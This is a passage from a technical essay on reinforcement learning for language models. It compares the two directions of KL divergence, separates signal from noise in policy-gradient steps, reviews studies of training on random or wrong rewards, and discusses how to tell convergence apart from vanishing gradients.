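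Once success is common, KL(old‖new) becomes the larger of the two. Raising the success rate from 0.5 to 0.99 gives 0.64 nats for KL(new‖old) and 1.61 for KL(old‖new), which are the previous step's values swapped. If a run took these two steps in succession, most of the logged movement would fall in the first step under KL(new‖old) and in the second under KL(old‖new).

### The case for KL(new‖old)

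The main argument for KL(new‖old) comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian observer starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis, and updates it to a posterior after an observation. The information gained from the observation is KL(posterior‖prior). Its average over all possible observations equals the mutual information between the observation and the hypotheses, which is not generally true of KL(prior‖posterior). If the old policy is the prior and the new policy is the posterior, the information gained is KL(new‖old).

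For a perfect 0/1 checker, the calculation takes two lines. Conditioning the policy on success removes every failing answer and divides the probability of each successful answer by p. Every remaining answer then has the same ratio of new to old probability, 1/p, so

KL(policy given success‖policy) = log₂(1/p) bits.

Conditioning on failure likewise gives log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. Success occurs with probability p and failure with probability 1 − p, so the average is

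p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) = h(p).

At p = 0.01, conditioning on success gives a divergence of 6.64 bits, conditioning on failure gives 0.0145 bits, and the probability-weighted average is 0.081 bits. For this idealised update, the average divergence exactly equals h(p), the upper limit on the information in one verdict.

The 6.64 bits are also a lower bound that doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. If the old policy has pass rate p on this prompt, any new policy that always succeeds has a KL(new‖old) of at least log₂(1/p), because the change in pass rate alone contributes that much. The divergence is larger if the new policy also changes how often it writes each correct answer relative to the others.

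### A gradient step is not conditioning

Conditioning on the verdict is a poor model of training, because conditioning on failure produces a policy that writes only failing answers, the opposite of what a trainer wants. The h(p) bits measure how much somebody who hasn't seen the answer learns from the verdict about which answer the policy sampled. The trainer already has the answer and wants to know which answers earn the reward.

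The analogy works in a special case. In the earlier multiple-choice question, the model picks each of the four options with exactly the probability that it is correct, so its policy is also a belief about the reward. Dropping a wrong guess raises the probability of each of the other three options from 1/4 to 1/3, and KL(new‖old) then equals the 0.42 bits of information in the verdict. A trainer would also want this new policy.

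A language model's policy is not a belief of this kind, because it may give one correct solution a probability of 0.3 and a rewording of it 0.0001, even though both are certain to pass.

The size of a training step also depends on choices that are not part of Bayes' rule. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that training with a penalty of β times KL(policy‖reference) amounts to minimising KL(policy‖target), where the target is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). This has the form of Bayes' rule, with exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence, but the trainer chooses β. For a prompt with p = 0.01, a β of about 0.22 gives a target pass rate of 0.5, and a β of about 0.11 gives 0.99. The target becomes the policy conditioned on success only in the limit as β goes to zero. Zhang and Ba describe the same limit for a finite group, where the target keeps only the group's best rollouts. At ordinary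 settings, a gradient step moves the policy a small part of the way towards such a target.

Choosing the direction that measures information gain in Bayesian updating doesn't make the logged divergence a measure of bits learned. If a coin toss decided the reward, policy gradients would still change the policy, but a Bayesian observer who knew about the coin toss would not update any belief about which answers are correct.

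KL(old‖new) can't serve as an information measure even in the idealised case of full conditioning, because it becomes infinite. The policy conditioned on success gives zero probability to failing answers that the old policy could write, so the log ratio log(π_old/0) is infinite for those answers. In the four-option example, ruling out one option makes KL(old‖new) infinite, though the observer has learned only 0.42 bits. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains models to match a known target distribution, avoids the same problem by giving every outcome in a sharply peaked target a small positive probability.

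A real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so KL(old‖new) is finite, but it has no useful upper bound. Suppose the old policy succeeds with probability p = 0.01. If the new policy fails once in a thousand attempts, KL(old‖new) is 6.8 nats. If it fails once in a million, KL(old‖new) doubles to 13.6 nats, though few users would notice the difference. KL(new‖old) rises only from 4.59 to 4.61 nats.

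### The case for KL(old‖new)

KL(old‖new) takes little extra compute to estimate, since the trainer can rescore rollouts it already has. It is very sensitive to outputs that the new model has made much less likely, which makes it unsuitable as a measure of information but useful for detecting behavior the model has lost.

Suppose a policy solves a problem correctly by one method 70% of the time and by another 30% of the time. An update then cuts the second method to 0.1%. The pass rate is unchanged, so the average reward doesn't reveal the shift. KL(old‖new) is 1.46 nats and KL(new‖old) is 0.35. As the second method's probability approaches zero, KL(new‖old) rises only to 0.36, while KL(old‖new) grows without limit. Losing the second method could matter later, on a related problem where only that method works.

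This advantage depends on the lost behavior having been common. Let p be the old pass rate and q the new one, and let a plus sign mark a policy restricted to its correct answers and a minus sign one restricted to its incorrect answers. Then

KL(old‖new) = KL between the pass rates + p · KL(old⁺‖new⁺) + (1 − p) · KL(old⁻‖new⁻)

KL(new‖old) = KL between the pass rates + q · KL(new⁺‖old⁺) + (1 − q) · KL(new⁻‖old⁻),

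where the first term takes the pass rates in the same order as the policies.

If the old policy had two equally common correct methods, and one of them falls to 1% of the correct answers in the step from p = 0.01 to q = 0.5, the divergence among correct answers is 1.61 nats in the direction KL(old⁺‖new⁺). Its weight is only 0.01, so it adds 0.016 nats. In the other direction, the divergence is 0.64 nats with a weight of 0.5, so it adds 0.32 nats. If correct answers were rare at the start, KL(new‖old) therefore rises much more when they become less varied, although people usually recommend KL(old‖new) for detecting lost variety.

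Measuring the divergence among correct answers separately avoids this problem. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a penalty called CoKL, KL(start⁺‖policy⁺), where "start" is the policy at the start of training. Over five random seeds, it compared CoKL with penalties on the overall divergence in each direction. CoKL kept correctness high and the mix of correct answers closer to the starting mix, while the other penalties either lowered correctness or let the mix drift further.

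### Evidence from training penalties

Researchers have tested the direction mostly by adding a penalty to the training objective and comparing the resulting models. These penalties usually penalize distance from the starting policy, whereas the step divergence compares consecutive policies. Researchers call KL(policy‖start) "reverse KL" and KL(start‖policy) "forward KL".

Researchers usually expect a penalty on KL(policy‖start) to let the policy concentrate on a few good answers, and a penalty on KL(start‖policy) to make it keep some probability on every answer the starting model might give. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried to use the second effect to stop reinforcement learning from lowering pass@k.

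Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers per problem from the starting model. Problems that the starting model nearly always solves go into a separate set, where the only training signal is a divergence penalty computed on its stored answers. The remaining problems get the ordinary reward and no penalty. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using problems from the Bird benchmark, and tested it on Bird and a second benchmark, Spider. To produce the single answer, the model always chooses the most likely token. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure that compares each policy with the average of the two.

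| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| Penalty on KL(policy‖start) | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, KL(start‖policy) | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The two directions perform almost equally on Bird, and KL(start‖policy) does clearly better on Spider, but every form of training lowered pass@16 on both benchmarks. On mathematics problems, which none of these models had trained on, the average pass@k was 60.4% before SQL training, 48.5% after training with the KL(policy‖start) penalty and 61.0% after DPH-RL with KL(start‖policy).

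When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, they averaged results over seven test sets, with k between 8 and 64. For Llama, pass@k was 55.1% before training, 49.6% with the KL(policy‖start) penalty and 54.4% with DPH-RL's KL(start‖policy). Mean single-attempt accuracy barely changed, at 20.0%, 20.1% and 21.3%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in the same order, pass@k was 65.4%, 68.0% and 70.4%, and mean single-attempt accuracy was 22.3%, 40.6% and 41.4%.

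Li and colleagues argue that the KL(policy‖start) penalty speeds up the loss of diversity, but their own SQL results don't support this. The closest comparison without a penalty is DAPO, which has the same clipping and sampling settings. Adding the penalty raised pass@16 on both Bird and Spider, though it made mathematics worse after SQL training, averaging 48.5% against DAPO's 52.6%.

The two sets of runs also differed in more than the direction of the divergence. The KL(policy‖start) runs applied the reward and the penalty to all problems, while the DPH-RL runs applied the penalty only to problems that the starting model had nearly mastered. Li and colleagues also kept a problem in that set only if one more sampled answer was correct. Minimising KL(start‖policy) on stored answers has the same gradient as ordinary supervised training on them, so DPH-RL was in effect rehearsing the model's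 own correct solutions. Such rehearsal might have preserved old abilities even if it had not been framed as a divergence penalty.

In the same experiments, Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using α-divergences, a family that runs from KL(policy‖start) at α = 0 to KL(start‖policy) at α = 1. Each time, they applied the penalty only to the nearly mastered problems. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% at α = 0.2 to 82.5% at 0.5 and 83.6% at 0.8. This suggests that direction itself matters, though less than the comparison of the two extremes implies.

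Results from *A Comedy of Estimators*, a December 2025 study, suggest the opposite. The study compared two stable forms of penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. One subtracts k1 from the reward, which penalises KL(policy‖start) over whole answers. The other adds k3 to the loss, as GRPO does. Although k3 estimates KL(policy‖start), differentiating it token by token gives the gradient of KL(start‖policy) at each position, given the text the current policy has written so far. Many GRPO runs have therefore logged KL(policy‖start) while penalising KL(start‖policy).

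Penalising k1 in the reward gave better models than using k3 in the loss alone. At β = 0.05, the average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college-level science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. Placing k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient of KL(policy‖start), also beat k3 in the loss alone. But these comparisons also change whether the penalty applies to whole answers or to separate tokens. The study attributes the advantage to unbiased gradients and leaves open why the two stable forms differ.

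Zhang and Ba compared the two directions while holding more of the set-up fixed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, penalising its divergence from a moving average of its own recent weights. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 36.4% with KL(policy‖average) and 42.3% with KL(average‖policy). But adding a term that moved probability away from the most likely tokens raised accuracy with KL(policy‖average) to 42.5%. The benefit of KL(average‖policy) therefore seems to have come from keeping the policy's entropy higher, which can also be done in other ways.

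Higher entropy isn't always helpful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that penalising KL(policy‖start) worked better than penalising KL(start‖policy) for mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that the latter kept entropy higher than was useful. The choice of reference matters too. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) built a reference by modifying the current policy, and found that KL(reference‖policy) worked much better than the opposite direction. It argues that forcing a close match to the modified policy does harm because that policy is only a rough guide.

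The results are too mixed to recommend either direction in general. Lambert notes that the usual expectation about covering and concentrating assumes a policy with a single peak, whereas language models have many. *A Comedy of Estimators* cites GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

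Some recent recipes avoid choosing a direction. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 train without a penalty on distance from the starting model. He also describes DPPO, an algorithm that uses total variation to limit drift between the policy that generated the rollouts and the one in training. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it doesn't depend on which policy comes first. For the step from 0.01 to 0.5, it is 0.49 either way.

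### From penalties to measurement

The direction that works better as a penalty isn't necessarily the better one to measure, because a penalty affects training through its gradient, while a logged divergence only reports a value. With k3 in the loss, the gradient can even follow one direction while the value estimates the other. The trainer can also measure either direction after any run, whatever penalty it used. *A Comedy of Estimators* did this and found that KL(start‖policy) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, but those models did worse on the tests even though they kept more of the starting model's behavior.

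Penalties also differ in scale, because they act on the distance from the starting model, which can build up over hundreds of updates until the two directions give very different values. A single update is usually small enough that the squared term, which is the same in both directions, dominates. A large effect of direction in a penalty is therefore no reason to expect a visible difference in the step divergence.

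Whether the divergence is logged or used as a penalty, KL(old‖new) responds weakly when a very rare output becomes common, and KL(new‖old) responds weakly when a fairly common output disappears. Estimating KL(old‖new) from stored rollouts takes the least compute, so it is the sensible default for routine monitoring of small steps. On prompts that the model has just begun to solve, the stored rollouts may contain no successes, so estimating KL(new‖old) from fresh rollouts is worth the extra compute.

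## How much of the movement comes from the reward, and how much from noise?

Some of the policy's movement comes from what the reward favours, and some from which answers the policy happened to sample. Even an accurate measurement of the step divergence doesn't separate the two.

### Signal and noise in one step

Each rollout contributes a gradient, which is its advantage times ∇ log π. Let g be the average contribution, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of a single contribution, which describes how widely the contributions scatter around g. A plain gradient step averages B independent rollouts and multiplies by the learning rate α, so the weights change by

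δ = α(g + e),

where e is the sampling error. It averages zero and has covariance Σ/B. Putting δ into the Fisher approximation, ½ δᵀFδ, gives one term in g alone, one in e alone, and cross terms that average zero. The expected step divergence is therefore about

½α² (gᵀFg + tr(FΣ)/B),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the signal and the second is the noise. Only the noise shrinks as the batch grows, and the two are equal when B = tr(FΣ)/gᵀFg.

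Two papers use similar ratios but leave out F. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a comparison of PPO and GRPO, defines the noise scale of a gradient as its variance divided by the squared length of its average. *SocialRL* (2026) uses the inverse, a signal-to-noise ratio, and points out that rescaling the gradient multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. Dividing every advantage by the same number therefore changes the step size but not the ratio.

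"Signal" here means the part of the gradient that repeats from batch to batch, even if it comes from a faulty reward or from the algorithm itself. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* therefore also measures alignment, which is how closely the direction of the average gradient matches that of the true policy gradient. PPO's value function can reduce noise, but it can also move the average gradient away from the true one. In the paper's experiments, PPO generally did better at small batch sizes, while at larger ones GRPO often overtook versions of PPO that relied heavily on the value function.

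### The coin-toss example

Take the two-outcome policy at p = 0.5, with one rollout per step, a learning rate of 1 and a fixed baseline of 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for a correct rollout and −0.5 for an incorrect one. With the true reward, a correct rollout has advantage 0.5 and an incorrect one −0.5, so θ rises by 0.25 in both cases. With a coin toss as the reward, θ rises or falls by 0.25 with equal probability. Since F is 0.25, every one of these steps has a divergence of

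½ × 0.25 × 0.25² = 0.0078 nats.

The movement is all signal with the true reward (g = 0.25, Σ = 0) and all noise with the coin toss (g = 0, Σ = 0.0625). The true reward carries 1 bit of information about whether the rollout was correct, and the coin toss carries none.

The same thing happens in a network of any size. With a 0/1 reward and a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is always 0.5 or −0.5, so the reward only determines whether the trainer adds or subtracts a given vector. Since ½ δᵀFδ is the same for δ and −δ, the size of a single-rollout step is, to this approximation, the same whether the reward is informative or random.

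With the true reward, every step in this example raises θ, although the average step shrinks as the pass rate nears 1. If each step equals its average, ten steps raise the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.87. Ten steps with the coin-toss reward partly cancel and typically leave the pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7.

A larger batch separates the true reward from the coin toss within a single step. With 64 rollouts, the expected divergence is still 0.0078 nats for the true reward but only 0.00012 nats for the coin toss.

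The true reward is free of noise here only because p is exactly 0.5. With a baseline equal to the pass rate, signal and noise are equal at a batch size of

1/(p(1 − p)) − 4,

which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 7 at p = 0.1 and 97 at p = 0.01.

### Noise from irrelevant choices

A language model also makes many choices that don't affect the reward. Suppose each answer in the example contains 1,000 choices of wording, each a fair coin toss with its own logit. After one rollout with the true reward, each wording logit moves up or down by 0.25 at random, adding 0.0078 nats to the step divergence. The total is then about 7.8 nats, of which only 0.0078 is signal. Averaging over 1,000 rollouts leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the noise to the same size.

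Longer answers contain more such choices. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrects his earlier explanation of how noise depends on length. The gradient of a T-token answer is a sum of T terms, one per token, so its variance contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances between pairs of terms. If all the covariances are positive, the variance can grow with the square of the length. This holds whether the whole answer or each token counts as an action, because both give the same gradient when there is a single final reward.

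With a coin-toss reward and a baseline of 0.5, the covariances between tokens are zero, because the gradient of the next token's log-probability has mean zero given any earlier text. The variance is therefore the sum of the tokens' variances. Quadratic growth requires a reward that depends on combinations of tokens.

### What Adam changes

Adam changes each weight by about αm/√v, where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. When noise dominates, the noise in the gradient and √v both shrink in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so their ratio stays about the same. A larger batch at the same learning rate therefore improves the ratio of signal to noise by increasing the movement from signal, while the movement from noise barely changes. This means that under Adam, a trainer can't identify movement from noise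 by checking whether it shrinks as the batch grows.

The running average m also damps noise. At the usual setting, which multiplies the old average by 0.9 at each step, a constant gradient moves a weight by α per step, while a gradient of random sign typically moves it by 0.23α. The average also includes gradients from earlier batches, so a batch whose advantages are all zero still changes the weights.

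These rules imply that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size to keep the effect of a given number of rollouts the same. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this scaling with GRPO and eight rollouts per prompt. With the learning rate scaled this way, batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts gave approximately the same learning curve per rollout. The largest batches did not fit the pattern, as expected once noise stops dominating.

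### Training on random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and random rewards produced the 21.4-point gain mentioned earlier. This is the best-known counterexample to the expectation that random rewards make a policy wander without improving it on average.

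| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Only the coin toss is pure noise. The box reward carries a real signal, but about format rather than mathematics. Shao and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may also help, because many are close to the right answer and because the model gets no reward unless the checker can find an answer to compare.

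The gains depended on the model and the test. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which had less consistent effects. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and the correct reward did clearly better.

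The starting score is also uncertain. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to prompts that meaningless placeholder text could substantially raise its accuracy before any training. Wu and colleagues found that it scored much higher without the official chat template, and attribute much of its apparent gain to adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the accuracies reported in *Spurious Rewards* and other papers with official or standardized evaluations.

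### Where the gains might come from

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, which it could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy by 10 points, about half the observed gain. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without training. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which may explain why strengthening existing tendencies helps some models and not others.

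This doesn't explain why a random reward would favour code. Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping is the cause. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes the incentive to go further, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. In the formula above, g would then be nonzero even with a random reward, because the signal would come from the algorithm. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

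The evidence on clipping conflicts. When Shao and colleagues removed it, random rewards gave no robust improvement over 650 steps, although some runs with other random seeds did improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* followed their settings for the same model, but accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. It lowered the policy's entropy, while training without it raised entropy, and accuracy could improve in both cases. If the outcomes of such runs depend mostly on chance, a few runs per condition could easily produce both sets of results.

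*Exploration vs Exploitation* also calculates that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This argument is weaker than the experiment because it compares absolute sizes, and a small, consistent bias can matter more than much larger noise. Under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, so if the correction always pushed in the same direction, averaging over about 300 rollouts would reduce the unclipped part to the size of the correction.

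The paper's own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. For a group of G rollouts, n of them correct, it defines damage as the advantage that the correct rollouts should have received but didn't. The average damage is n(G − n)/G, which falls as the pass rate rises above one half. But this equals the total advantage that the correct rollouts would have received from a true reward, so on average the random reward removes all of that advantage at every pass rate. The formula can explain why stronger models are disrupted less, but not why they improve.

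Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that the model had memorised test problems, which fits the weak results on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also failed to complete any problem from LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, when given the first 60% of the problem. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, did not show similar gains, while a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model did. When trained without clipping, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, and then its gradients exploded.

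Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the rollouts. They took two of their OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, and trained both on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of rollouts. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The gains must therefore depend on something in the weights of the model being trained, not only on the quality of the answers that were randomly rewarded.

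The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) also find that the effect of such rewards depends on the training prompts.

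Averages can mislead when runs vary this much. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run, so it had far more room to rise than to fall. If a single logit controlled accuracy and chance moved it up or down by 2 with equal probability, accuracy would end at 54% or 2%, an average gain of 14 points with no signal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started close to 50%, where such movements cancel, so this can't explain its gains.

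Random rewards most plausibly amplify useful behaviour the model is already capable of, partly by chance and perhaps partly through a bias in the algorithm. Memorisation may still account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Wrong rewards can still do harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling, two techniques meant to stabilise training, did no better than plain GRPO on truly noisy labels.

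### Which rollouts carry the most signal

Even with a correct reward, some rollouts provide more information than others about how to raise the pass rate. Goel and Li (2026) propose a measure of this, called sample leverage, in *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*. They wrote the article for Applied Compute, a company that sells this kind of training and so has an interest in the result.

Their derivation starts from the average gradient of the log-probability among successes and among failures:

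successes: ∇p / p

failures: −∇p / (1 − p).

At a pass rate of 0.1, the average for successes is nine times as long as the average for failures. Goel and Li assume that individual rollouts scatter equally widely around both averages, so a success has nine times the signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging m rollouts improves that ratio only by √m, so it takes 81 failures to match one success. They define leverage as

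(1 − p)/p for a success, and p/(1 − p) for a failure,

which is the square of GRPO's normalised advantage. Of 100 rollouts at p = 0.1, the 10 successes have a total leverage of 90 and the 90 failures a total of 10. At p = 0.9, the failures are the valuable ones.

The factor of 81 assumes that successes and failures are equally noisy. Goel and Li argue that they should be about equally noisy because only a few tokens affect the reward, while all of them add noise. This argument is less convincing when successes and failures differ in length. If noise grows in proportion to length, the factor rises to 162 when failures are twice as long as successes and falls to about 40 when successes are twice as long as failures.

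Leverage also doesn't measure information. At p = 0.1, a success carries 3.3 bits of surprise and a failure 0.15, a ratio of 22. Leverage doesn't show that hard problems teach more, either. It compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, so its average is 1 at every pass rate. If two prompts have the same logit gradient and the same noise, the squared signal-to-noise ratio per rollout is proportional to p(1 − p), so a rollout at p = 0.1 contributes on average only 36% as much as one at p = 0.5.

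Goel and Li used leverage to discard rollouts before the gradient calculation. From each group, they kept the smallest set that reached a chosen share of the total leverage, which freed some processors to generate more answers. They tested only one model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics problems with 32 rollouts per problem. Every run with this method scored at least as well as the baselines for the same training time. But they did not report a run that discarded the same number of rollouts at random, so the benefit may come partly from reassigning processors. They had also removed problems that the model solved in none or all of four attempts.

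### Controls a trainer can run

One way to estimate the noise in a step is to shuffle the rewards within each group. Each group keeps the same number of successes, but the rewards are assigned to random rollouts. The trainer computes the real and shuffled updates from the same weights, applies each to a copy of the model, and compares their step divergences.

In the earlier group with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 at p = 0.25, the real update raises θ by 0.1875, which gives a divergence of 0.0033 nats. Shuffling moves the reward to a wrong answer three times out of four, and θ then falls by 0.0625. Over all four placements, the average change is zero and the average divergence is 0.0011 nats. In a language model, where most choices are irrelevant, the shuffled step may be nearly as large as the real one. With Adam, the trainer should leave out the running average m for this comparison, because m would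 carry gradients from earlier real rewards into the shuffled update.

For a control that lasts a whole run, rewards assigned by coin toss are cleaner than shuffled rewards, which still depend on how many rollouts were correct. Shao and colleagues recommend using random and format rewards as baselines and testing on several model families. Mao and colleagues' proof that random rewards convey nothing about correctness also holds only if the correct answers don't influence when to stop or which checkpoint to keep. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score can make chance variation look like a gain.

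Comparing two halves of a batch requires no fake rewards. Let a and b be the average gradients of the two halves, so that the full gradient is (a + b)/2. Then

¼ (a + b)ᵀF(a + b) = aᵀFb + ¼ (a − b)ᵀF(a − b).

The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so aᵀFb equals the signal, gᵀFg, on average. The last term equals the noise, tr(FΣ)/B, on average. The cosine between a and b, computed with F as the inner product, is about one third if signal and noise are equal in the full batch, and about zero if there is no signal.

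The trainer can estimate aᵀFb without writing out F, which has a row and a column for every weight. To do this, it applies each half's update to a separate copy of the model, scores the same fresh answers with both copies, and averages the product of the two changes in log-probability. For small steps, that average is α²aᵀFb. All rollouts for a prompt should stay in the same half. Rollouts that share a group baseline have advantages that sum to zero, so dividing a group between the halves would artificially push the halves' gradients in opposite directions.

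The choice of split also affects what counts as noise. Goel and Li distinguish noise from sampling rollouts, noise from sampling prompts, and the mismatch between training problems and real use. With 24 prompts and 32 rollouts each, as in their main runs, averaging divides the rollout noise by 768 but the prompt noise only by 24. More rollouts per prompt can't reduce the prompt noise, and the mismatch remains at any batch size.

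A trainer can also separate signal from noise by varying the batch size. Suppose plain gradient steps from the same weights have an average divergence of 0.010 nats with 64 rollouts and 0.004 with 256, with the number of prompts growing in proportion. Fitting signal + noise/B, where B is the number of rollouts, gives a signal of 0.002 nats, which is 20% of the movement at the smaller batch size and 50% at the larger. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* uses the logged gradient norm as a rougher indicator, since it should fall as the batch grows when noise dominates.

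A mismatch between the generation and training engines would make this fit overestimate the signal, because the mismatch adds a term that doesn't shrink as the batch grows.

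## Does a small divergence mean that training has converged?

When both the signal and the noise in the updates are close to zero, the policy barely changes from step to step, and the logged step divergence is small. This can happen because training has converged or because the reward provides no signal to learn from, and the log can look the same in both cases.

### Groups with identical rewards

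As the worked example showed, GRPO gets no gradient from the reward when all the rollouts in a group score the same. With eight rollouts and pass rate p, the probability of this is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical rewards | 92% | 43% | 0.8% | 43% | 92% |

A prompt that the model almost never solves therefore produces as few updates as one it almost always solves. The average reward distinguishes these two cases for a single prompt, but it may not for a whole training set. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.01 and half have 0.99, the average reward is 0.5 and 92% of groups are uniform. The average reward is also 0.5 if every prompt has a pass rate of 0.5, but then fewer than 1% of groups are uniform.

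The share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, a quantity defined in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), shows the difference. It is easy to log because the trainer already has the rewards, and counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately makes it more useful. In a GRPO run on MATH with eight rollouts per prompt, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that the share of steps with uniform groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper treats this as a worsening failure, but its count combines both kinds of group, and a model that was mastering its training problems would produce the same rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, lists a reward standard deviation near zero as a warning sign of a failing run, though it can equally be a sign of success.

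Some prompts improve slowly for reasons other than uniform groups. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps on which each prompt contributed to the update, again with eight rollouts. Slow prompts averaged 2.14 such steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 slow prompts had at least as many of these steps as the average learnable prompt.

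Some training systems leave uniform groups out of the log. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes DAPO as dropping these groups after generation and filling the batch with new prompts. The updates can then stay at their usual size even when the model has solved most of the training set or is failing at most of it. In such a run, the number of dropped groups is more informative than the step divergence.

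A penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point still applies when the advantages are zero. It pulls the policy back unless the policy hasn't left that point, in which case the penalty has no gradient either and the policy doesn't change. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the penalty dominated the updates during training on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

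*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent whose training collapsed. Over 29 steps, its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and its reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. By the end, nearly every group contained only failed attempts, and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) was 0.034, down from 0.31. *LEGO-RL* does not count this as a trend because the norm fluctuated too much, but someone looking only at its final value could have concluded that training had converged.

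### Vanishing gradients far from the optimum

More rollouts per prompt would make uniform groups rarer, but the gradient can be tiny even with unlimited rollouts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ s^(2/3).

V is the average reward on one prompt, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers the policy might write. L is the answer's length in tokens, and γ limits how strongly the weights can affect the network's raw outputs. V doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If s is close to zero, the gradient is too, even if the policy could be much better.

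A shorter argument shows why. Subtracting V as a baseline changes nothing on average, so ∇V is the average of (r − V) ∇ log π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, which gives

‖∇V‖ ≤ s · √(tr F),

where F is the Fisher matrix. In the one-logit example both factors equal √(p(1 − p)), and the two sides are equal. The gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99.

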